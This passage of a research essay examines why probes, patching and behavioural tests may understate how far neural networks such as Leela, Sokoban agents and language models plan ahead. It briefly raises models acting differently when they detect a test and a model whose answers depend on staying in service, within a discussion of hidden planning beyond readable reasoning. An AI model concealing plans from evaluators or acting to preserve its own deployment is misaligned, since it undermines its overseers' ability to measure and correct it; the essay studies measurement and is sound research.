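Someone who hadn't seen the head would probably have started with a linear probe. Suppose it receives the same two hidden states and gives each candidate square the score

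a · h_y + b · h_t₁

where a and b are learned weights. The second term is identical for all 64 candidates, so it can't affect which one wins. The probe has to choose the square from h_y alone, as if the first ply didn't matter. But one square may be the right follow-up to a knight move and another the right follow-up to a queen move. A linear probe could still succeed if the network had already marked the correct square in that square's own hidden state. Jenner and colleagues compared their probe only with a random network, so nobody can say from their results how much a linear probe would have missed.

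A linear probe given the whole board could easily memorise the training puzzles and then fail on new ones. With 49,152 inputs and 64 possible answers, it would have to learn more than 3 million weights from about 16,000 puzzles. The bilinear probe has only about 49,000 weights because it uses the same two matrices for every square. It worked about as well with matrix sizes other than 32.

Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but random changes did similar harm. The evidence that the network uses the third ply therefore comes from patching and from the attention heads.

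### How the choice of puzzles affects the result

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a listed best line for both players. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The weaker network gives each of the player's moves at most 10% | Exclude puzzles that simple rules can solve |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Ensure that Leela favours the listed line |
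| The weaker network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50% | Make the third ply predictable |

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent of the original set.

The first condition makes look-ahead easier to find, so the results don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. It also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were noticeably weaker in the other 17 per cent of selected puzzles. This bias towards sacrifices probably makes Leela's look-ahead seem more typical than it is.

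The other two conditions leave out positions where Leela may look ahead but researchers would struggle to detect it. Suppose the opponent has two equally good replies and Leela has computed a different answer to each. A probe that must predict a single square can be right only half the time. Including such positions would shorten the measured horizon even though the network looked just as far ahead.

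Puzzles that Leela fails to solve pose a similar problem. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that a puzzle has one correct line but many incorrect ones. If Leela plays the wrong first move, they don't know which continuation to search for, and they acknowledge that this makes look-ahead along another line difficult to demonstrate. If a probe for the correct third ply failed in such a puzzle, Leela might still have looked three plies ahead along an incorrect line.

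Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the right move but its later layers discard it. The bilinear probe still decoded the third ply of the correct line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Patching the third ply's target square again had an unusually large effect. Restricting the analysis to solved puzzles had therefore excluded thousands of positions in which Leela looks ahead. But Sandmann and colleagues also searched only for the listed best line, so their results don't show what continuation Leela computes after the wrong move it plays.

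Even some of the solved puzzles show no effect. Filan reports Jenner's guess that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler cues are sometimes enough to determine the move. If so, disrupting the third ply in those puzzles would change nothing, and patching would miss a future move that the network represents. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### From the third ply to the seventh

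*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh plies. Cruz describes the result as look-ahead of "up to seven moves", but these are also plies, so the whole line is three and a half full moves long. The seventh ply is the player's fourth move and comes six plies after the move Leela is choosing.

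Cruz reports most of the effects beyond the third ply in graphs and words instead of exact figures. The two numbers in the table below come from Jenner and colleagues:

| Ply | Whose move | Effect of patching its target square | Success of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opponent | No significant direct effect | High |
| 3 | Player | Large (1.88) | High (92%) |
| 4 | Opponent | No significant direct effect | High, but lower than for ply 5 |
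| 5 | Player | From strong to barely visible | High, but lower than for ply 3 |
| 7 | Player | Small in most types of puzzle | Slightly better than on a random network |

The two methods give different results for the opponent's moves. The probe predicts them well, but patching their target squares hardly affects Leela's choice of move. This may be because the measured effect of patching is the drop in the log odds of Leela's first move. If patching removes information about the opponent's best defence, that first move looks no worse and may even look better, so its log odds don't fall. Jenner and colleagues suggest this explanation for the second ply, and add that the opponent's reply in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much preparation. In either case, someone who relied on patching alone could conclude that Leela doesn't take the opponent's moves into account.

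The square matters in the same way. Cruz found that patching the squares pieces start from had negligible effects, even for plies whose target squares mattered a lot. The layer matters too. The probe usually worked best around layer 13 and was much less accurate at the last layer, where the network mainly needs its next move. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have measured a shorter horizon.

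### Different effects at the same distance

Cruz also sorted the puzzles by the squares where pieces land. Each digit in a label stands for the target square of one ply, and a repeated digit means the same square. In a 112 puzzle, for example, the player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves to a different square.

Among puzzles with five plies, the effect of patching the fifth ply's target square depended on the last three digits:

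| Puzzle type | Last three plies | Effect of patching ply 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures where the player just moved; the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures where the opponent just moved | Barely visible |

The fifth ply is equally distant in all three types, but someone who tested only 11233 puzzles could report a horizon of three plies, while someone who tested 11223 puzzles would report at least five. The same ordering appeared for the third ply and, less clearly, for the seventh, so Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at each distance.

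The head that Jenner and colleagues found supports this suggestion. In puzzles of type 112, patching its whole output reduced the log odds by 0.73, more than patching any other head did in three-ply puzzles. In some longer puzzles, it also carries information to the first ply's target square from the target squares of the fifth and seventh plies. But patching it has little effect in types 11222 and 12223, which depend strongly on another head in the same layer that matters little in three-ply puzzles. In other types, such as 12234, no single head has a strong effect. A researcher who tested only the head found in the shorter puzzles would have missed part of the mechanism in the longer ones.

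### Does the network fade, or the measurement?

Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The main evidence is that the probe and patching, which measure different things, both give weaker results at greater distances. But several features of the method would weaken the results at greater distances even if the network represented every ply equally well.

Leela's plan may not include the seventh ply of the listed line. Few puzzles of that length were suitable, so Cruz loosened the conditions and used about 2,200. Cruz required Leela to give a probability of at least 50 per cent to each of the first three plies, but not to the later ones. The opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious either. If Leela's plan had a 10 per cent chance of departing from the listed line at each ply after the third, as in the example of the 20-step plan, a probe that read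 the plan perfectly would score 81 per cent at the fifth ply and 66 per cent at the seventh.

A mismatch of this size can't explain the whole decline, because the probe for the seventh ply did only slightly better than it did on a random network. Some of the rest may be due to having only about a tenth as many puzzles as in the main set, which left less data to train and test the probe.

Patching has a different weakness for distant moves, because it measures only how far the network's rating of the first move falls. If a line wins a rook by the fifth ply and a pawn by the seventh, removing information about the pawn hardly lowers that rating. Each altered position also differs from the original in only one detail, and if that detail doesn't affect what the network stores on the seventh ply's target square, patching that square changes nothing.

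The network probably represents distant plies less clearly, since the probe's decline is so steep. But these results don't show how much of the decline comes from the network, and they don't establish a limit on how far ahead it looks. The listed lines in the longest set were exactly seven plies long, so the experiment couldn't have detected look-ahead to a ninth ply. Seven plies is better read as a lower bound for the puzzles in which both methods find an effect, and the evidence for the seventh ply is much weaker than for the third.

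Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or recognising sophisticated patterns. A network might have learned that an arrangement of pieces makes both g6 and h4 important, without working through the moves that connect them. The represented horizon could then be several plies long even if the look-ahead depth were only one ply.

### More than one line

To look for alternative lines without having to guess them, Cruz chose puzzles where Leela favoured two known lines. Leela had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30 per cent, and then give a high probability to one continuation after each. The four important target squares, for the first and third plies of each line, also had to be different from one another. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

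Patching the third ply's target square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two continuations. If Leela prepared only for the line it preferred, patching the other line would not be expected to affect its choice. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single best line, and the four groups that Cruz analysed contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Leela was undecided in all of these puzzles, so they don't show whether it considers alternatives when one move is clearly best.

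Jenner told Filan about a similar test that the team tried on a few puzzles but never published. In these puzzles, two different first moves led to checkmate. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers intervened on one of the moves, but not when they intervened on both. The combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate ones, as it should be if either move is enough to win.

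In these positions, a probe for the line Leela eventually plays would miss half of its look-ahead. Ideally, researchers wouldn't have to name a line in advance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* partly meets this goal with a newer Leela network. Its method breaks the network's computation into features, much as transcoders do for language models, and finds those that most affect each candidate move. Researchers still choose which first move to explain, but they don't have to specify the continuation.

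In one worked example, this method recovered look-ahead like that found by Jenner and colleagues, along with more of the steps in the computation. It also showed that Leela evaluates candidate moves largely separately. The 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves in a position overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. This suggests that testing only the features behind Leela's preferred move would miss most of the computation behind its second choice, though it doesn't show how far ahead Leela follows either move.

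## How tests of behaviour miss long horizons

Researchers found look-ahead in Leela by reading and editing its activations. Behavioural tests don't require access to activations, so they also work on people and on systems whose internals are secret. But these tests can understate how far ahead a network plans, because behaviour also depends on how the network acts on its plan and how the researcher set up the test.

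### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

The most direct behavioural test poses problems that take k steps of foresight, as with the star graphs. A failure may mean that the network didn't look k steps ahead, or that it carried out a good plan badly. Small chances of error at each move add up over a long solution, as in the forced mates of up to five moves.

The rule for picking moves also affects how strong a network appears. Sandmann and colleagues entered Leela's policy network in a tournament without its usual tree search. The same network was rated 2268 when the program always played the move with the highest probability, but 1367 when the program sampled each move from the network's probabilities.

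A network can also fail a behavioural test because of a competing habit. To look for one, Sandmann and colleagues extended a technique called the logit lens to read out which move Leela favours after each of its 15 layers. For each reading, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the part of the network that turns hidden states into move probabilities. The readings made sense as chess moves. When each layer's choices competed as a separate player, the ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 1082 after the eleventh and 1670 after the fourteenth.

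Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if Leela drops a winning move that an earlier layer favoured. Using the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also checked that Leela, once shown the right first move, gave each of its own later moves in the line a probability above 50 per cent. About 46 per cent of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two.

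Two results make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the puzzles, even though one of so many layers might favour the right move by chance. In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the attention step of the last layer, so the network dropped it in the final stage of its computation. The look-ahead mechanism also affected the network's earlier preference for the right move. Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move led at the next-to-last layer, then cut the one attention connection that carries information from the third ply's target square back to the first's. The right move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, other parts of the network's computation evidently supported the move.

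Most of the right moves that Leela dropped give check or capture something. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer's favoured moves improved four scores related to safety, such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the late layers shifted increasingly towards safe play.

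They then tested whether this caution caused the failures by steering the activations at the next-to-last layer so that Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, a much larger gain than random vectors produced. With steering, Leela also found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they hadn't used to choose the steering strength.

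This is good evidence that caution contributes, but steering did more than recover solutions Leela had already found. With steering, Leela solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, and also 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before, probably because bold play suits puzzles. Since steering led to 519 new solutions, these rates imply that about 450 of Leela's roughly 1,140 failures in the general set were forgotten solutions. A researcher who counted only successes would have recorded these 450 or so as failures of foresight.

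Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's training favoured the wrong moves it played in the forgotten puzzles. The policy network is trained to match how often a tree search tries each move, so they ran that search on these puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have favoured that move. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimate was also higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move it played. A test that compared these estimates would have counted nearly all of these puzzles as solved.

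The late layers are still useful overall, since the last one adds about 600 rating points. Caution leads to wrong moves mainly in positions that call for a sacrifice, which are common in puzzle collections. The causal experiments cover only one network, although Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several others.

### Extra time to think

A second approach is to give a network more time and see whether it does better. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the DRC agents that later researchers probed, proposed defining planning by behaviour instead of mechanism. On this account, an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra thinking time.

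To test the last of these, they made trained Sokoban agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agents gained only extra computation. On medium-difficulty levels, the DRC agents' success rate rose by about 5 per cent. The researchers tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels. A simpler recurrent network, an LSTM without the grid-shaped memory, didn't improve. Bush and colleagues later found a similar benefit for their own agent on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels.

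A gain like this is evidence that the agent was still working something out. The absence of a gain is much less informative, because the agent may already have finished. Suppose a Sokoban level takes twelve rounds of computation to plan, and the agent must have the plan before its first irreversible push:

| Agent | Rounds per move | Move on which it pushes | Rounds completed by then | Benefit from a pause |
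|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 3 | 2nd | 6 | Solves the level |
| Pacing | 3 | 4th | 12 | None |
| Deep | 6 | 2nd | 12 | None |

If a researcher makes the hasty agent wait for two moves, it completes its twelve rounds and reaches the same plan as the others. Only the hasty agent improves with the wait, although all three can plan equally far ahead.

Like the pacing agent, real DRC agents sometimes walk in circles early in a level, and they seem to do this to gain time to plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced agents to wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. In another test, they made the agent stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed its original route for 30 moves or more.

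They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more these agents stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that most of the circling gives the agents time to compute.

The standard test compares an agent that is made to wait with one that already waits when it needs to, so it understates how much the agent depends on extra computation. The measured gain from six steps of waiting was 4.7 per cent. In the levels that the agent solved only after waiting, its usual mistake without the wait was to push the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

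The gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps and grew a little until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the agent was getting better at judging when to pause. Someone who tracked only the gain on medium levels might be misled into thinking that the agent was planning less.

More layers can also reduce the need for extra time. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents with two and four layers. The four-layer agent has more complete plans at first, but the two-layer agent catches up over the next few moves, early enough to perform as well. A pause at the start would presumably improve the two-layer agent's opening plan more than the four-layer agent's.

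A ResNet would fail this test even if it planned, because it has no memory between moves and repeats the same calculation on the same board while it waits. Taufeeque and colleagues did find a plan in their ResNet that influenced its moves, and the ResNet that Guez and colleagues trained solved 96 per cent of standard levels. A network that did the work of search during training also gains little from waiting, because it has little left to compute when it plays.

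The choice of levels also matters. The best DRC agent of Guez and colleagues solved 99 per cent of standard levels, so waiting could add at most one percentage point. They built the medium set from levels that a small agent had failed ten times with its memory erased after every move. Carrying a calculation from one move to the next is therefore especially likely to help on these levels.

One version of the test for language models is to repeat the problem in the prompt. Greenblatt has shown that this substantially improves the answers that recent models give to maths problems without written reasoning, as he recounts in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). The repeated text gives a model more positions at which to compute, but each position still passes through the same number of layers. If the number of layers limits how far ahead the model can look, repetition may not help.

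### Fitting a search model to moves

A researcher can ask what search depth best explains a player's moves, instead of scoring successes. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues did this with people in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). They used a game similar to noughts and crosses, played on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins.

They assumed that a player judges a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and adding up the counts with a weight for each pattern. Their model of a player then searches in the following way:

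1. It evaluates the position after each possible move and discards the moves that look much worse than the best one.
2. It takes the most promising line and adds the opponent's possible replies.
3. It updates the values of the earlier moves, assuming that each side picks its best option.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it stops, which happens at random.

The model also overlooks some patterns and adds random noise to its evaluations, so it makes mistakes as people do. For each person, the researchers adjusted the pattern weights, the size of the search and the rates of error until the model's choices matched that person's as closely as possible. The planning depth is the length of the best line in the resulting search. For 40 people who played each other, the fitted models predicted 40.8 per cent of moves in games not used for fitting, far more than chance.

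Most people's fitted depth was between four and six moves, counting both players' moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that the average fitted player expands 636 positions to reach a depth of about five.

Estimates of how far ahead a player looked depend on how we assume the player evaluates positions. Suppose a chess player declines to take a pawn on the edge of the board with a knight. If the knight took the pawn, the opponent would cut off its retreat, the player would make some other move, and the opponent would capture the knight. A player who evaluates positions only by counting pieces would have to look four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, to see the loss, but one who can recognise a trapped knight would need to look only two moves ahead.

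| How the researcher assumes the player evaluates positions | Shallowest search that predicts the refusal |
|---|---|
| Counts the pieces | 4 plies |
| Also marks down a knight with no safe retreat | 2 plies |
| Also marks down a knight that could soon lose its retreat | 1 ply |

Suppose the player counted pieces and looked four plies ahead. A researcher who assumed the third evaluation could explain the refusal with a one-ply search, and would understate the player's depth. If the player had only recognised a risky square, a researcher who assumed it counted pieces would overstate the depth. More games help only if they contain positions where the competing explanations predict different moves. Some explanations predict the same move in every position, because a deeper search and a better evaluation can be exactly equivalent.

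Van Opheusden and colleagues tested how much this problem affected their results. When they compared 22 alternative models, they still found that stronger players planned more deeply. They also report that their method can distinguish greater depth from changes in the pattern weights, as long as the patterns are in the model. If people learn patterns that the model lacks, they might mistake that learning for deeper search. They acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though they have no evidence for it.

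The estimated depth also depends on the rule for ending the search. The standard model often keeps searching when nothing it finds could change its decision. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the fitted depths were lower. People's moves alone can't show when they stop searching, so they can't show which estimate is right. Depth increased with practice under a range of stopping rules, so that finding is more trustworthy than the figure of four to six.

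Other evidence helps establish that people search at all. The fitted models partly predicted how long people took over each move and which squares they looked at. A shorter time limit also lowered the fitted depth, as it should if the depth reflects computation. But players with more time didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns, so a test based on results alone would have missed the change in depth.

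*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* offers one way to look for missing patterns. It trains neural networks on a very large set of human moves to estimate how well any model could predict those moves. If the fitted search model predicts them much less accurately than the networks do, it has left something out. The problem is harder when the player is a neural network, because nobody can write down its evaluation as a short list of patterns.

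Even with the right evaluation, the fitted depth may depend more on the test than on how far the player can plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes people collecting gems in puzzles whose minimum planning depth ranged from one to eight. At every level, the model with exactly the minimum depth best explained most of their opening choices, probably because people plan only as far as they need to. A researcher who used only the depth-two puzzles would have measured a depth of two in people who could plan much further.

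Many psychological studies use tasks that require only a few steps of planning, so they can't measure how much further ahead people can plan. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* criticises the widely used two-step task because it requires thinking only two steps ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues chose a larger game partly to avoid this limit.

### Rewards now and later

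The tests so far measure look-ahead depth. A researcher can measure an outcome horizon by offering the network a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Such a test can't detect a concern with anything that happens after the test ends.

Suppose an agent runs a simulated orchard with a single plot, which it can plant only once. Strawberries pay 2 points in the first year and nothing afterwards. An apple tree pays 1 point a year from the fifth year on. A walnut tree pays 100 points in the fortieth year. Each agent knows how long the test will last and adds up its points over the years it takes into account:

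| Length of the test | Agent counts 1 year | Agent counts 10 years | Agent counts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Strawberries | Strawberries | Strawberries |
| 10 years | Strawberries | Apples | Apples |
| 50 years | Strawberries | Apples | Walnuts |

In the five-year test, all three agents look short-sighted. The apple tree would yield only 1 point before the test ends and the walnut tree nothing, so strawberries are the best choice even for the agent with the longest outcome horizon. In the ten-year test, the agent that counts 10 years is indistinguishable from the one that counts 50.

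An agent that plans 50 years ahead but doesn't know when the test will end plants walnuts in the five-year test and scores zero, the worst result of the three. A researcher who looked only at scores would rate it the poorest planner, but one who looked at what it planted would see its long horizon.

A short test can reveal something about longer horizons if it varies the sizes of the rewards. An agent that discounts rewards by a factor γ per step values 10 points twenty steps away at 10γ²⁰, which is 4.4 points if γ is 0.96 and 9.8 if γ is 0.999. If offered 9 points now instead, the agent with the lower γ will take them and the other will wait.

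But the differences soon become tiny as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes the effective horizon ten times as long, but it raises the value of the delayed reward by less than 2 per cent, to 9.98 points. A little randomness in the agent's choices would hide that difference. The method also assumes that the agent applies the same discount at every distance and to every kind of reward. If an agent discounted points steeply but its choices also depended on one event 500 steps away, offers of points over twenty steps would not reveal that dependence.

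Longer tests can also miss long horizons, because near and distant aims often lead to the same act. Every agent in the orchard should water its plot, so seeing one do so doesn't show which years it takes into account. A language model whose answers depend only on today's rating would have reason to answer carefully, and so would one whose answers also depend on remaining in service next year.

Suppose two such models would act differently in 5 per cent of situations. If a researcher tests 20 situations at random, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the models will act the same in all of them. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a difference, the researcher needs to test 59 situations, or about 3,000 if the models differ in only one situation in a thousand. Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested.

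### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known "time horizon" in AI measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, not how far ahead it plans. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long people take, then reports the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) cites a value of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

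METR describes the measure as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. "Serial" means that the work has to happen in order, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A value of nearly five hours doesn't mean that the model plans five hours ahead, or even that it works for five hours, since the agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

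A long task may need little foresight. In METR's own example, someone is debugging a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only given what they have already tried. Nobody could plan the tenth fix at the start, because the tenth problem hasn't appeared yet. An agent could complete the task by remembering what it had done and choosing a sensible next step each time, much as a driver can reach Hamburg by reading the signs at each junction.

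A short task can also require deep look-ahead. A strong chess player may find a forced mate in five, which is nine plies long, within a minute, so it would count as a one-minute task on METR's measure. A rising time horizon therefore doesn't show that a model plans further ahead, and a model with a short measured planning horizon may still be able to complete long tasks.

A variant of the measure comes closer to the computation inside a forward pass. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff find that the time horizon on tasks that models complete without any written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. This is relevant to how much a model can work out without writing anything that people could read. But the horizon is still measured in human time, and two problems that each take a person five minutes can differ greatly in how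 many steps ahead the solver has to look. In Greenblatt's version for maths problems, even the human times are estimates, which he got by asking Claude Opus 4.5 how long a typical competitor would take.

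## Telling an undetected plan from an absent one

A sceptic could object that these causes of understatement let someone keep believing in a hidden plan whatever the experiments show. If a linear probe finds no plan, the plan may be encoded nonlinearly. If a nonlinear probe finds none either, perhaps the plan is spread over many components. If patching several of those components has no effect, the network may have spare copies of the plan.

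The objection is fair, so an explanation of why a test missed a plan gives no reason to believe in the plan unless it leads to a prediction that researchers can test. For example, if several attention heads share a plan, replacing those heads together should change the output, as it did when Ma and Rui patched five heads in Gemma-3-27B. If the output doesn't change, that explanation has failed.

The sceptic can also point out that probes make the opposite mistake.

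### Predictable futures and unused information

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If its hidden state encodes the current number x in linear form, a linear probe can predict the number k steps ahead as x + 2k. After the 6, it would correctly predict 26 for ten steps ahead. The measured horizon then extends as far as the researcher tests, although the model only has to add 2 each time. A baseline given the text would do equally well.

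Probes can also recover information that isn't needed for a network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in one network's hidden states with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started from random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still better than guessing.

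In an artificial version, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden states. The hidden states of large language models have far more room for incidental information, including information about what comes next. The rhymes were probably incidental in this way, since probes could read them at the line break but most models didn't use them.

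Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. That is reasonable if the probe would have found the information had it been there, but with plans this is usually in doubt.

### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

Even when a network uses information later, it may not have computed it for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why the information is present. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one token because a later token will need it, even if it doesn't help with the current token. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the current token, and the result happens to be useful later.

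To separate them, the researchers changed how models are trained. Ordinarily, training uses an error at token 50 to adjust the computation at token 20 if token 50 drew on it. *Myopic training* blocks that adjustment. The computation at token 50 can still use the results from token 20, but training no longer shapes the computation at token 20 to help with token 50. The myopia gap is how much worse the myopic model predicts than an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

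They first tried this on a task designed to need pre-caching. A two-layer transformer read random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each step it had to output the current number or, with probability p, the sum

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. The ordinary models' error, scaled for how often the sum was needed, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, the upper figure being the error from always answering zero. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when p was 1 per cent, which gave each sine a 90 per cent chance of not being used in any later step.

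On ordinary text, the gap was small. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design had a prediction loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. Among the Pythia models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

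These losses are averages, so occasional planning could go undetected. If only one token in twenty benefited from pre-caching, an average gap of 0.12 would mean a gap of 2.4 at those tokens, enough to make the right token 11 times as probable.

Even under myopic training, a model could learn to represent "accountant" before choosing "an" over "a", because doing so helps immediately. Wu and colleagues' test would count this representation as a breadcrumb, but it meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence against preparation that helps only with later words, but it is little evidence about whether the model looks ahead to choose the current word.

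In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at token 40 may also appear at token 5, where it does nothing. They also repeated the myopic test with tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is much larger than in GPT-2, though the models and texts differ too much for a direct comparison. Probes for simple grammar worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching helped with something other than simple grammar.

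Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B they removed one learned feature at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed. For a feature at token i, they computed

Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁

where dⱼ is the change in the model's prediction of token j. A high Q means that the feature matters mostly for later tokens. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one and checked which features the maps relied on. The maps relied less on features with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

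The result also suggests that probes for future tokens miss much of what a model prepares. Many of the features with extreme values of Q related to computer code or the formal structure of text. For example, a feature that tracks an open bracket can affect many later tokens without indicating which token comes five places later. A probe for that token could overstate planning by picking up breadcrumbs, and could also understate it by missing what the model has pre-cached.

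### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Limits on computation could in principle show that a plan is absent without any probe, since a network can't carry out a search that its design doesn't allow. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that enough processors working side by side can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to much higher precision. Following five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles is a standard example of a task that probably lies outside the class.

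The limit concerns how problems grow, so it doesn't give a maximum number of steps for a particular network. It also allows a lot of search, because many searches don't have to be done one step at a time. Suppose a network receives a list of one-way links between points. After one layer, each point's hidden state might list the points one link away. The next layer can add to each point's list the lists of all the points on it, which extends its reach to two links. The following two layers extend it to four links and then eight.

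Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps in this way, for any k of at least 3:

| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 12 | 513 |

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that L layers are enough to solve the simpler problem of whether two points are connected at all, for points up to 3^L links apart. The number of layers therefore only weakly limits any search that can run in parallel.

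A network may not learn to do everything it has the capacity to do. Ye and colleagues also show that a simplified transformer learns the general method only if most of its training graphs are within its capacity. If too many are larger, it learns to rely on how many links each point has. In the star-graph experiments, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained an eight-layer transformer on one chain length at a time, and it never learned to connect chains longer than three steps. Adding layers didn't help. By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, eight layers are enough for 33 steps, so the limit came from training rather than the number of layers.

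None of these limits applies to the outcome horizon of a learned value function, because the network learns the values during training and doesn't have to search for them when it runs. The number of layers can rule out a long sequential calculation within one pass, but not a choice that depends on distant consequences.

### Five designs

Experiments therefore have to do most of the work. Each design below addresses a different reason why a plan might escape detection. The costs are rough estimates:

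| Design | What it guards against | Main cost on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to hold a known plan | An unknown detection rate | Extra training of copies of the model |
| Probes of rising power, with controls | Nonlinear codes | Access to activations, and more data at each level |
| Patching many components together | Spread-out or duplicated plans | Access to activations and about 100,000 short runs |
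| Targets stated as goals | Plans without listed steps | Little for a few chosen goals; up to a second training run to find goals without guessing |
| Inputs that differ only in a distant consequence | Learned values, and codes that no probe can read | Thousands of short runs, with no need for access to activations |

### Planting a plan to find

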